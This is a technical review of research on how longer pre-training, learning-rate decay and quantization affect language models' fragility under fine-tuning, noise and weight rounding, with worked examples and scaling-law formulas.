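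The fine-tuning result has been reproduced. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints on Anthropic-HH and TULU with three random seeds and three learning rates. Ordinary fine-tuning again gave worse results from the later checkpoints, but the decline disappeared when they switched gradually from the pre-training objective to the new one. Their work makes it less likely that the decline was an accident of fine-tuning, but it could still be an accident of pre-training because they used checkpoints of the same model.

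### Adding noise to small models

To find the cause, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15, 30 and 90 million parameters, each at six budgets from 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. For the 30-million-parameter model, which they report on most fully, that is about 130 to 4,300 tokens per parameter. They did a separate, complete training run for each budget, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end.

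They measured these models by perplexity, which expresses the loss as a number of equally likely tokens (about seven for a loss of 1.95). Perplexity on held-out web text shows how much of the pre-training remains after a modification. Accuracy would be a poor measure because models this small get most benchmark questions wrong anyway.

The simplest modification has nothing to do with learning. They added a random number to every weight:

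new weights = old weights + noise, with noise drawn from N(0, γ²Σ)

The matrix Σ describes how widely the weights varied at random initialization. Layers that started with larger weights therefore get more noise, but a model trained on 128 billion tokens gets the same amount as one trained on 4 billion. The factor γ scales the noise and ranged from 0.0025 to 0.04.

For a given amount of noise, perplexity rose more the longer the model had been pre-trained. Springer and colleagues call this progressive sensitivity. Longer pre-training can still be worthwhile, since a model that starts out much better can lose more and still end up better. The outcome depends on whether the extra pre-training improves the model faster than it increases the damage from noise.

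As a made-up example, suppose that over four successive doublings of the training text, perplexity before the noise is 30, 28, 27 and 26.5, and that the noise adds 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.5. Perplexity after the noise is then 31, 29.5, 29 and 30, so the model with noise gets worse at the last doubling even though the model without noise is still improving.

The real models followed the same U-shaped curve. Adding more noise increased the damage and made it grow faster, so the curve turned upwards after fewer tokens. With little noise, the curve may turn upwards only after a very long pre-training run, or beyond the range of the experiment.

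One possible reason for the growing damage is sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises when the weights move slightly. Springer and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss around the weights of models trained on 32, 64 and 128 billion tokens, and used it to predict how much adding noise to the weights would raise the loss. The predictions were accurate for very small amounts of noise, but the true loss was well above the prediction for larger amounts. It was also well above the prediction along the straight line from a model's original weights to its fine-tuned ones. Curvature at the starting point therefore accounts for only part of the damage.

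### Fine-tuning the small models

Long pre-training might make a model fragile only to random changes in its weights, such as noise, and not to the changes fine-tuning makes, which help with a task. To test this, Springer and colleagues also fine-tuned the small models on ten datasets, including mathematical text, computer code and several kinds of classification.

Fine-tuning used the same learning rate for all pre-training budgets to keep the changes to the weights equal in size. The distance the weights moved was roughly proportional to the learning rate and hardly depended on the length of pre-training. This rules out the most obvious objection, that the longer-trained models degraded more because fine-tuning had moved their weights further.

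The results looked much like those with noise. At a fixed learning rate, fine-tuning raised perplexity on web text more in models with longer pre-training. At high enough rates, the final perplexity followed a U-shaped curve as pre-training lengthened, and it began to rise earlier at higher rates. Perplexity on the fine-tuning task itself sometimes followed a U-shaped curve too.

In practice, nobody has to use the same rate for every model. A developer with a fragile model can take smaller steps, and whether this solves the problem depends on how the best rate for the new task changes as pre-training gets longer. Springer and colleagues distinguish three cases:

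- If the best rate stays the same, the growing sensitivity does its full damage. Both the new skill and the old knowledge eventually get worse.
- If the best rate falls slowly, the new skill can keep improving, but the smaller steps don't fully make up for the greater sensitivity, and the old knowledge still suffers.
- If the best rate falls quickly, both keep improving, and longer pre-training does no harm.

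When they chose the best rate for each small model separately, the datasets differed a good deal:

| Fine-tuning data | New task eventually got worse | Web text eventually got worse |
|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | yes | yes |
| GSM8K (mathematical text) | no | yes |
| StarCoder-Python (code) | no | yes |
| MR (film reviews) | no | yes |
| SIQA (questions about social situations) | no | no |
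| TREC (sorting questions by type) | yes | no |

RTE behaved as if the best learning rate had stayed the same, and SIQA as if it had fallen quickly. GSM8K, the code and the film reviews were in between. TREC fits none of the three cases, because the new task got worse while the old knowledge did not. The scheme helps in thinking about the trade-off, but it doesn't predict which datasets will cause trouble.

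The results for larger models also vary with the fine-tuning dataset. With longer pre-training, OLMo-1B did worse at both new and old skills after fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, but only at old ones after LLaVA. A developer could protect the old skills by choosing a learning rate below the one that works best for the new skill, but the model would then learn the new skill less well. An instruction-tuned model, for example, would follow instructions less well but keep some knowledge it would otherwise lose.

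### Why learning one more thing can hurt

Springer and colleagues explain mathematically why a better model should be easier to damage, using a network simple enough to analyse completely. The network only multiplies its input by two d-by-d matrices, W₁ and W₂. Pre-training has to make the product W₁W₂ equal to a target matrix, and the loss is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the product and those of the target.

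Any such target breaks down into d independent components, which they call features, each with a strength σ (a singular value, in linear algebra). Mathematicians had already shown that if the weights start out very small, the model learns these features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. With longer pre-training, the model therefore learns more of the weaker features.

A feature adds σ² to the loss until the network learns it, so longer pre-training always helps as long as the weights are not changed afterwards.

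Now add noise with standard deviation γ to every entry of both matrices. The network stores a feature of strength σ as √σ in each matrix, because the two have to multiply to σ. Noise in W₁ gets multiplied by the √σ stored in W₂, which produces an expected squared error of dγ²σ. Noise in W₂ does the same through W₁. Together they add 2dγ²σ. (The two lots of noise also multiply each other, but that error is the same however many features the network has learned, so it drops out of the comparison.)

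The change in the noisy network's loss from learning one more feature is the cost minus the benefit:

2dγ²σ − σ² = (2dγ² − σ)σ

This is positive, so that the new feature makes things worse, whenever 2dγ² is greater than σ.

Take d = 100 and γ = 0.05. Then γ² is 0.0025 and the threshold 2dγ² is 0.5.

| Strength of new feature | Loss removed by learning it | Loss added through noise | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
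| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.20 | +0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | +0.04 |

Learning a feature of strength 0.6 still lowers the loss after noise, but learning one of strength 0.4 raises it. The benefit shrinks with the square of the strength while the harm shrinks only in proportion to it, so the harm outweighs the benefit for weak features. Training learns the strong features first, so once it reaches features too weak to help, every later one also raises the loss. The loss after noise therefore falls to a minimum and then keeps rising, as it did in the experiments.

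The formula also explains why more noise makes the turning point come earlier. Halving γ to 0.025 cuts the threshold by three quarters, to 0.125, and the feature of strength 0.4 becomes worth learning again. If the noise is low enough that even the weakest feature is above the threshold, there is no turning point. Springer and colleagues write of the "inevitability" of catastrophic overtraining in this setting, but their proof requires enough noise, relative to the weakest feature, for a turning point to exist.

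Suppose the network is fine-tuned on a new task that uses the same features with different strengths. Fine-tuning moves every feature the network has already learned from its old strength to its new one. A feature it hasn't learned stays at zero, because training can't build on a feature that is absent from both matrices. On the old task, each learned feature therefore adds (new strength − old strength)² to the loss, and each unlearned one adds (old strength)².

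For a feature with an old strength of 0.4, the cost if unlearned is 0.16. If the new task needs it at 0.6, fine-tuning costs only 0.04, and it was still worth learning. If the new task needs it at 1.0, fine-tuning costs 0.36, and on the old task the network would have been better off never having learned it. The break-even point is a new strength of twice the old one. (The formal theorem assumes more than four times, which leaves room for the errors of a finite training run.)

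A penalty for moving away from the pre-trained weights reduces this effect. If the penalty is weighted equally with the loss on the new task, fine-tuning stops halfway, at 0.7. The loss on the old task is then 0.09, less than 0.16, so learning the feature is beneficial again. But the network stops 0.3 short of the best value for the new task. A low learning rate involves the same trade-off.

### What a linear network leaves out

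The linear theory explains OLMo-1B's forgetting but not its lower score on AlpacaEval, the result most relevant to instruction-following. Springer and colleagues define the turning point by the loss on the old task. If we work out the loss on the new task in the same network, without a penalty, it falls with every feature learned in pre-training, because fine-tuning can set a learned feature to exactly the right strength but cannot adjust an unlearned one. More pre-training therefore always makes fine-tuning more successful at its own task in this network.

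The theory can't predict a turning point for a real model either. A language model has many nonlinear layers, and nobody can list its features and their strengths, so there are no values to use for d and σ. The theory also assumes that the new task uses exactly the same features as the old one. This simplifies the mathematics but is unlikely to hold when a model trained on web pages is fine-tuned to give helpful replies.

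It also models pre-training as a series of infinitely small steps, which can't account for a learning rate that changes during the run. It therefore shows that longer training can be enough to make a network fragile, but doesn't establish whether longer training made OLMo-1B fragile.

### Behaviour and capability

Of these measures, AlpacaEval comes closest to measuring behaviour. It tests whether a model answers an instruction well, but the judge's choice also depends on what the model knows and how well it writes. A score that is 3 per cent lower could mean that the model ignored more instructions, made more mistakes or only wrote less appealing replies. A test with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit, would have distinguished between these possibilities.

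ARC, PIQA, HellaSwag and Winogrande measure capability. Their fall after fine-tuning does bear on reliability, since it means the model lost some of what it had learned, but what it lost was knowledge and reasoning. The image tests also mostly measure capability. One of the five, POPE, tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture, which is closer to behaviour, but Springer and colleagues give its score only as part of an average, and that average didn't fall. Perplexity on web text measures how well the model predicts that text.

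None of the measures covers calibration, or whether a long answer stays on its subject. They also don't test whether a model keeps its behaviour after modification. All the fine-tuning started from models that had only been pre-trained, so it tested how well a model *acquires* instruction-following. Many users instead fine-tune a model that already follows instructions. If progressive sensitivity applies there, an over-trained model should lose more of its good behaviour in that second round of fine-tuning, which this experiment didn't include.

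### Larger models and the learning rate

In the preprint, Springer and colleagues report finding no catastrophic overtraining in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters, for up to 3 trillion tokens. The published version drops that statement from the main text and puts the 7B results in an appendix. The 7B result matters to anyone who wants to apply the overtraining finding to larger models, particularly because the abstract of a workshop version had called the phenomenon "both fundamental and universal".

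The 7B result is limited evidence that longer pre-training is safe, because three trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter for a 7B model, compared with about 2,500 for OLMo-1B. OLMo-1B was still improving after fine-tuning at 1.5 trillion tokens, or 1,250 per parameter. If the ratio determines the turning point, the 7B model was far from reaching it. A 7B model would need about 13 trillion tokens to match OLMo-1B's ratio at 2.3 trillion. Some released models are trained that far, such as Llama 3 8B, which saw 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

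But it is only a guess that the ratio of tokens to parameters determines when longer pre-training starts to hurt. Larger models may simply be more robust, or the turning point may depend on the data, the optimiser or how different the fine-tuning task is from the pre-training text. The small models showed the effect at three sizes, all less than a tenth the size of OLMo-1B. Testing the guess would require fine-tuning checkpoints of a 7B model at 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens per parameter.

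Evidence from other models is mixed. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) describes experiments that slightly disturbed fine-tuning runs and measured the barrier of high loss between the resulting models. Longer pre-training made small vision models more stable by this measure but some language models less stable. One of these was MultiBERT, which had gone through its training data about 100 times, so ordinary overfitting could explain its result.

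The other main difficulty is that the OLMo-1B checkpoints come from a single training run, during which the learning rate was falling. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint had been trained on more text than the 2.3-trillion-token one, but its last steps were therefore also smaller. Springer and colleagues point this out, and it is why they lowered the learning rate to zero in each of their small runs.

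It also limits the practical advice one can draw. A developer who decided to stop at 2.3 trillion tokens would plan a shorter run and lower the learning rate fully by its end, rather than release a checkpoint from the middle of a longer run. Springer and colleagues had no such version of OLMo-1B to test. If the small steps at the end of training make a model fragile, the shorter run would produce a fragile model too. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the falling learning rate does cause the fragility.

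## Whether token count or the learning-rate schedule makes a model fragile

Either the extra text or the falling learning rate could have made OLMo-1B fragile by its last checkpoint. If the amount of text was the cause, any small model will become fragile when trained for long enough, whereas if the learning rate was the cause, a lab could avoid the problem in a long run by choosing a different schedule. Rofin and colleagues attribute the fragility to the schedule but do not claim that the number of tokens makes no difference.

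### Why a falling learning rate could make a model fragile

Developers lower the learning rate during a run because large steps keep overshooting the nearby minimum of the loss. Cosine and linear schedules lower the rate across the whole run, while warmup-stable-decay holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it only near the end. The rate usually ends at zero or a tenth of its peak.

Lowering the rate reduces the loss, but it also lets the weights settle in places where the loss curves more steeply. A single weight is enough to see why. Let x be its distance from the best value, and suppose the loss is ½sx², where s is the sharpness. The slope at x is sx, so a step at learning rate η moves the weight to

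x − ηsx = (1 − ηs)x

With η = 0.1 and s = 15, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so the weight overshoots the minimum but ends up half as far away each time. With s = 25, each step multiplies x by −1.5, and the weight moves further away. The weight can settle only where the sharpness s is below 2/η, which is 20 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 200 at 0.01.

Real networks seem to become about as sharp as the learning rate allows. Earlier work that Rofin and colleagues build on found that plain gradient descent moves into sharper and sharper regions until it reaches the limit of 2/η, then stays near it. Nobody has proved that the same happens in language models, whose optimisers adjust the step for each weight separately and estimate the slope from small random batches of text.

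Sharpness matters for fine-tuning because moving the weight a distance d from its best value raises the loss by ½sd², where s is the sharpness. If the model is ten times as sharp, the same change raises the loss ten times as much. A rise in sharpness during pre-training would therefore produce the progressive sensitivity that Springer and colleagues observed.

### Sharpness in released models

Rofin and colleagues measured sharpness at successive checkpoints of five released models. Calculating the curvature directly takes too much computation for a model with billions of weights, so they added a tiny amount of random noise to every weight and measured how much the next-token predictions changed. They checked this shortcut on a model with 14 million parameters, small enough for the full calculation, and the two measures followed each other closely.

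Sharpness increased over the course of pre-training. Two of the models, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, used a warmup-stable-decay schedule. In both, sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and climbed steeply once the rate began to fall.

The researchers then fine-tuned the checkpoints on Anthropic-HH for 500 steps and tested them on six sets of multiple-choice questions. At high fine-tuning learning rates, later checkpoints lost more accuracy. In SmolLM3, the loss of accuracy jumped at the point in pre-training where the learning rate began to fall. Fine-tuning also rotated the model's internal representations (the main directions in which a layer's activity varies) by about the same angle at every checkpoint up to that point, and by much more at later checkpoints.

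SmolLM3's results are hard to explain by token count alone. The model was still training at a constant learning rate after 3.8 million steps. At roughly 2 million tokens a step, that is over 7 trillion tokens, or about 2,500 per parameter. OLMo-1B had begun to do worse after fine-tuning when pre-trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, yet SmolLM3 showed no sign of growing fragility until its learning rate began to decay.

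The timing could still be misleading, because a model's data may change along with its learning rate. Kotha and Liang (2026) note in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that many labs switch to higher-quality text in the decay phase. Rofin and colleagues tried to isolate the learning rate's effect by continuing SmolLM3's pre-training twice from the same checkpoint, for 2,000 steps each time. One run kept the rate constant, and the other lowered it to zero over the last 1,000 steps. Sharpness hardly differed between the two runs and, if anything, fell slightly in both. Rofin and colleagues suspect that the runs were too short or that the text they substituted for SmolLM3's own mix disturbed the result, and they say they can't claim causality.

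They have a better account of how sharpness leads to forgetting. They measured the loss on the new task and the rotation of the representations partway along each of OLMo-1B's first 100 fine-tuning steps. The angle of rotation grew in proportion to the length of the step, but the loss fell by less and less, so long steps disturb more of the old model for the same gain on the new task. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a short step cuts the loss by 0.10 and rotates the representations by 1 degree, while a step twice as long cuts it by 0.15 and rotates them by 2 degrees. Cutting the loss by 0.30 then takes either three short steps and 3 degrees of rotation, or two long steps and 4 degrees.

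Starting from a later, sharper checkpoint had the same effect as increasing the step size. A fine-tuning learning rate that is low enough for an early checkpoint can therefore be too high for a late one.

All the tests here measured accuracy. Rofin and colleagues tracked how well each model fitted its fine-tuning examples but not how well it then followed new instructions, so their results explain lost knowledge and reasoning better than they explain OLMo-1B's lower AlpacaEval score.

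### The same model with and without decay

A cleaner test is to pre-train the same model on the same number of tokens under different schedules. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pre-training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on educational web pages under seven schedules. One held the learning rate constant after the warm-up. The other six were two versions each of cosine, linear and warmup-stable-decay, one ending at zero and the other at a tenth of the peak rate.

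The 1-billion-parameter model saw 350 billion tokens, or about 280 per parameter, and the researchers repeated the experiment with 2 trillion, or about 1,600 per parameter. They give 500 billion tokens for the larger model. (Its listed batch size and number of steps multiply out to a trillion, so the ratio could be about 60 or about 125.)

They then fine-tuned every model on the Tulu 3 instruction mixture, trying learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ and keeping the one with the best AlpacaEval score. The table compares the constant schedule with the version of warmup-stable-decay that ends at zero. Both schedules have the same learning rate for about the first three quarters of training.

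| Model | Learning rate in the last quarter | Average accuracy before tuning | AlpacaEval after | TruthfulQA after | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 350 billion tokens | constant | 58.0 | 84.0 | 43.4 | 35.9 |
| 1B, 350 billion tokens | falls to zero | 58.5 | 82.3 | 40.2 | 36.7 |
| 8B, 500 billion tokens | constant | 66.3 | 79.7 | 42.5 | 42.7 |
| 8B, 500 billion tokens | falls to zero | 67.1 | 77.3 | 39.9 | 43.7 |
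| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | constant | 60.7 | 78.1 | 38.7 | 34.5 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | falls to zero | 62.2 | 76.0 | 38.4 | 33.7 |

Before tuning, the models with decay were better in all three pairs. After tuning, the constant-rate models led by about 2 points on AlpacaEval, the closest of these tests to instruction-following. Averaged over the three tests, the constant schedule beat the best of the six decaying ones by 0.3, 1.1 and 0.7 points. Yano and colleagues give a single result for each schedule, so the smallest of these leads could easily be chance.

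They also estimated the sharpness of the 1-billion-parameter models throughout pre-training. By the end, the models trained with learning-rate decay were two to three times as sharp as the one trained without it. Model, data and token count were the same, so this comparison provides the causal evidence that Rofin and colleagues lacked. Rofin and colleagues' short rerun may have found nothing because its decay lasted only 1,000 steps, compared with some 20,000 in Yano's warmup-stable-decay runs.

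The link from sharpness to behaviour is weaker. Across the seven schedules, sharper models tended to do worse after tuning, with a correlation of −0.71, but with seven points chance alone would produce one at least that strong about 7 per cent of the time. The MMLU column doesn't fit well either. If sharp models forget more, the models with decay should have lost knowledge, yet at 350 billion and 500 billion tokens they scored slightly higher on this test of knowledge. (Guessing earns 25 per cent on MMLU, so the smaller models were not far above chance.)

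The constant learning rate's advantage in instruction-following also disappeared when Yano and colleagues added mid-training, a stage that many labs now put between pre-training and fine-tuning, in which the model trains on selected high-quality text. The 1-billion-parameter model with a constant rate throughout then scored 79.4 on AlpacaEval, the same as the best model with decay. After 2 trillion tokens of pre-training and 500 billion of mid-training, it scored 66.2, against 66.8 with decay. The 8-billion-parameter model did clearly worse without decay, scoring 64.1 against 69.7.

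Yano and colleagues still rank the constant schedule first in all three cases because it had the best average over seven tests. For the 8-billion-parameter model, school mathematics and reading comprehension contributed most to that average. A developer who cared most about instruction-following would have chosen a different schedule.

### Fragility without decay

Three sets of results suggest that fragility grows with token count even among models that have all had the same learning-rate decay, or none at all, which would mean that decay is not the whole explanation.

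The small models of Springer and colleagues all finished at a learning rate of zero, yet those with longer runs were more fragile. This rules out the simplest decay explanation, in which only the final rate matters, but time spent at low rates could still matter. If the rate falls gradually over the whole run, a run of 128 billion tokens spends 32 times as many steps below any given rate as a run of 4 billion, which gives the model more time to drift into sharp regions.

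The table above also allows a comparison that Yano and colleagues don't discuss. Of the two constant-rate models with 1 billion parameters, one was trained on almost six times as many tokens as the other. Before tuning, the model trained on more tokens was better by 2.7 points. After tuning, it was worse on all three tests, by 5.9 points on AlpacaEval, 4.7 on TruthfulQA and 1.4 on MMLU. That looks like catastrophic overtraining in a model whose learning rate never fell.

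But the two runs also differed in other ways. The longer run used batches four times as large, which makes each step less noisy and tends to lead training to sharper regions of the loss surface, much as a lower learning rate does. The AlpacaEval reference model may also have changed between the runs, though this wouldn't affect the TruthfulQA and MMLU scores, which don't use one. Oddly, the model trained on more tokens has the higher reported loss, 2.63 against 2.43, so the two losses may have been measured on different text. The comparison is worth repeating with equal batch sizes, because nobody else seems to have made it at this scale.

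The third set of results comes from research on plasticity loss, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning new things. This differs from forgetting, since a network can retain everything it has learned and still learn slowly. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens of English, then 5 billion of Chinese, and so on through eight languages, before repeating the sequence with fresh text. The learning rate stayed constant apart from a short warm-up at each change of language.

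After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not among the eight languages, and then discarded the copy. They measured how quickly the copy learned Vietnamese by the area under its loss curve, where a smaller area meant faster learning.

At first, knowing more of the other languages helped all but the smallest models. The area shrank by about 0.5 per cent for the 53-million-parameter model and by more than 1.5 per cent for the largest. Eventually every model began to learn Vietnamese more slowly. The smallest two got worse from the first cycle, while the 83-million-parameter model improved until the seventh. The researchers fitted a formula to these turning points:

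T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins.

| Parameters | Tokens before the decline | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 23 billion | 4,500 |
| 314 million | 690 billion | 2,200 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 1.8 trillion | 1,800 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 9 trillion | 1,300 |

The figure for 1 billion parameters is close to the point at which OLMo-1B began to degrade. The formula is also consistent with the results for the 7-billion-parameter models that Springer and colleagues tested, which were all trained on fewer than 9 trillion tokens and showed no clear decline. If the formula holds, a larger model can be trained on more tokens before the decline begins, but fewer tokens per parameter. Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would be well past that point. However, the formula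 extrapolates a long way from models of at most 314 million parameters, and even within that range, the 12-million and 53-million-parameter models lie well off the fitted line.

The 5-million, 12-million and 27-million-parameter models also lost plasticity when trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages, so switching languages was not the cause. The researchers found no cause inside the networks either. Weights tended to grow, some units became nearly inactive (more than 95 per cent of them in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model), and some attention heads, the parts that pick out relevant earlier tokens, focused on almost nothing or almost everything, but none of these changes matched the timing of the decline across models. The researchers don't report sharpness.

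These experiments show that token count can harm a model without any learning-rate decay, but the harm may not be the same as OLMo-1B's. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured how well the models predicted Vietnamese text, not whether they followed instructions, and they didn't test how much of the other languages the models forgot. Their results also point in the opposite direction from those of Rofin and colleagues, who describe over-trained models as quicker both to learn new things and to forget old ones. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, OLMo-1B was worse at both the new skill and old ones. Sharpness could explain why it lost old skills, and plasticity loss could explain why it learned the new one less well, but nobody has tested this.

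Pre-training normally makes a network much more stable. *The Butterfly Effect* reports that pre-trained networks withstand disturbances orders of magnitude larger than freshly initialised ones do. The language models that became less stable with longer pre-training are exceptions. The experiments used models that other teams had pre-trained, so they can't separate the effect of pre-training length from that of the learning-rate schedule.

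On present evidence, learning-rate decay is one cause of fragility, but probably not the only one. It clearly makes a model sharper, but its effect on behaviour after tuning is a point or two, and mid-training can erase that effect. Token count alone harms very small models, but the only evidence that it harms a model of ordinary size is a comparison with several flaws. Settling the question would require training one model to several token counts, with and without decay and with the same batch size, then giving every version the same instruction tuning and using a program to check each one's compliance.

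### Reducing the damage

Developers can reduce fragility without knowing its cause, most easily by fine-tuning at a lower learning rate. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion parameters at a range of learning rates and compared them at the point where they fitted the Anthropic-HH examples equally well. The models trained at lower rates had kept more of their accuracy on other tasks. The researchers recommend the lowest rate that doesn't harm the new skill, but they didn't measure what that rate is.

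Another remedy is to start fine-tuning from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate decayed. Kotha and Liang compared two ways of training a 150-million-parameter model on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. The first was ordinary fine-tuning after pre-training and its learning-rate decay had finished. The second introduced the new data near the end of pre-training, during the model's only learning-rate decay. To match the second method's loss, ordinary fine-tuning would have needed 2.8 times as much instruction data, 6.4 times as much mathematics and 9.9 times as much code.

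Kotha and Liang think the gain comes from not having to reset the optimiser and raise the learning rate again. They ask developers to publish the model and the optimiser's state from before the learning rate decays. Yano and colleagues ask for models trained without decay. Outsiders can't use this remedy until developers release them.

The gradual switch that Patil and colleagues tried on OLMo-1B, which they call loss smoothing, minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

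(1 − α) × (loss on pre-training text) + α × (loss on instructions)

The weight α starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1, after which training continues as usual. For OLMo-1B, the rise took 16, 64 or 128 steps. Fine-tuning lasted 141 steps on Anthropic-HH and 483 on TULU, so the rise could take up most of the run or very little of it.

Patil and colleagues tested seven OLMo-1B checkpoints, including three from beyond 2.4 trillion tokens, whereas Springer and colleagues tested only one from that range. With loss smoothing, AlpacaEval scores and accuracy on general tests held steady or improved as pre-training got longer, and the last checkpoint gave the best result on TULU. Patil and colleagues show these results only as curves and don't state how large the gains were.

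This result matters to the dispute over causes but can't settle it. Whatever happened to OLMo-1B late in pre-training, its last checkpoint could still produce the best instruction-tuned model, and the damage depended on how abruptly fine-tuning began.

The gradual change may matter less than the old text itself. Patil and colleagues also tried constant replay, in which pre-training text makes up half of the loss throughout fine-tuning, and this helped OLMo-1B too. In a similar experiment, they fine-tuned an image classifier on new kinds of picture. Its accuracy on the original kinds was 14 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, but 84 per cent with either constant replay or smoothing over the whole run. On the new pictures, all three methods scored about 76 per cent, with smoothing ahead by a fraction of a point.

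Kotha and Liang found that replay can speed up the learning of a new task, even though the model spends part of its time on something else. In their 150-million-parameter models, mixing general web text into fine-tuning helped as much as having between 1.09 and 1.87 times as much data on the new task, with the smallest gain for code. Those models had seen fewer than 30 tokens per parameter, so the benefit of replay doesn't depend on over-training.

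Replay also helped Llama 3.1 8B, which is heavily over-trained. It improved accuracy at navigating websites by up to 4.5 per cent and at answering questions in Basque by up to 2 per cent. Meta has not released the model's pre-training data, so the replayed data was similar public text. Replay requires extra computation, and fine-tuning takes twice as long if half the steps go to replay.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues mention another option, stronger weight decay, which has to be chosen before pre-training starts. They cite a finding by Han and others that it makes a model better at learning new things later but raises the pre-training loss. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step and is separate from lowering the learning rate. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used the usual setting of 0.1 for their own models, all of which lost plasticity.

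## Quantization: what rounding the weights does to over-trained models

Quantization stores each weight of a finished model in fewer bits. Developers usually train with 16 bits per weight, but many users run the model with 8 or 4 to save memory and produce text faster. In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026) measured an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at 15.3 gigabytes and 110 tokens a second in 16 bits, and at 3.8 gigabytes and 339 tokens a second in 4 bits. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) describes quantization as part of the default way to run models locally or on a tight budget. People therefore often run a different version of a model from the one whose test scores they have read.

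A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. A common method splits the weights into groups of 128 and spaces 16 levels evenly from the smallest weight in each group to the largest. Suppose the weights in one group run from −0.30 to 0.45. The levels are then 0.75/15 = 0.05 apart, so a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.15, a weight of 0.012 becomes 0, and no weight moves by more than 0.025. With 8 bits there are 256 levels, and no weight moves by more than 0.0015. A single unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If the largest weight were 1.20, the 4-bit levels would be 0.10 apart.

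The simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest level. Better ones, such as GPTQ and AWQ, run sample text through the model and round the weights to change each layer's output as little as possible. Either way, the weights change slightly in ways unrelated to learning, much like the noise Springer and colleagues added to their small models. If progressive sensitivity holds here too, rounding should damage models more the longer they were pre-trained.

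### A law for the added loss

Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, tested this on Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints from the whole of training. They took 20 checkpoints of each of six models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and rounded them with GPTQ to 4, 3 and 2 bits. The last checkpoints had seen 206 billion tokens. The researchers measured how much the rounding raised the loss on 1,000 web texts, and fitted

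added loss = 0.017 × D^0.5251 / (N^0.2261 × P^5.4967)

where P is the number of bits per weight. Doubling the tokens raises the added loss by 44 per cent, and doubling the parameters lowers it by about 15 per cent. Going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies it by nearly five.

The table applies this law to the three models from the first section, which took about the same compute to train and have nearly equal loss.

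| Parameters and tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss before rounding | Added at 8 bits | Added at 4 bits | Added at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion, 300 billion | 1.1 | 1.99 | under 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.94 | 0.002 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| 8 billion, 12 trillion | 1,500 | 1.95 | 0.008 | 0.35 | 1.72 |

Rounding the weights to 8 bits makes no practical difference to any of the models. At 4 bits, the under-trained model is almost unaffected, but the probability the over-trained model assigns to the true next token falls by about 30 per cent on average. The over-trained model's loss was within 3 per cent of the others' before rounding and is about 15 per cent higher afterwards.

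The last row shouldn't be taken literally, because 12 trillion tokens is nearly 60 times the most used in the fit. For Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same formula gives an added loss of 0.40 at 4 bits. Yet Ayadi and colleagues found that 4-bit versions of that model answered trivia questions almost as accurately as the original. Accuracy is a coarse measure, but an increase in loss that large should noticeably reduce it. The constants from Pythia probably exaggerate the damage to today's models.

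Ouyang and colleagues explain the trend by how far the weights move during training. Early in training, the weights changed substantially between checkpoints, so a small rounding error was within their normal variation. Late in training, they often changed only in the third or fourth decimal place, and rounding pushed them outside their recent range. But weights also move less when the learning rate falls, as it did throughout Pythia's training, so this explanation doesn't separate the effect of the number of tokens from that of the learning rate.

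### The point at which more text hurts

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found the same trend in models they trained themselves, with a complete run for each token budget. The models had 30 to 220 million parameters and were trained on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, or up to nearly 900 tokens per parameter. In their fitted law, the loss added by quantization grows as D^0.51/N^0.34, where D is the number of training tokens and N is the number of parameters. Each bit removed from the weights multiplies the added loss by about 5.4.

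They also worked out when extra pre-training becomes harmful. Two parts of the rounded model's loss depend on the number of tokens:

B/D^β + K × D^γ

The first is the usual token term. The second is the loss from rounding, with K standing for the effects of model size and bit width. As with the noise in the experiments of Springer and colleagues, the total falls to a minimum and then rises. The minimum is at

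D = (βB / γK)^(1/(β + γ))

At the highest ratios of tokens to parameters, the rounded models in the experiment did begin to get worse.

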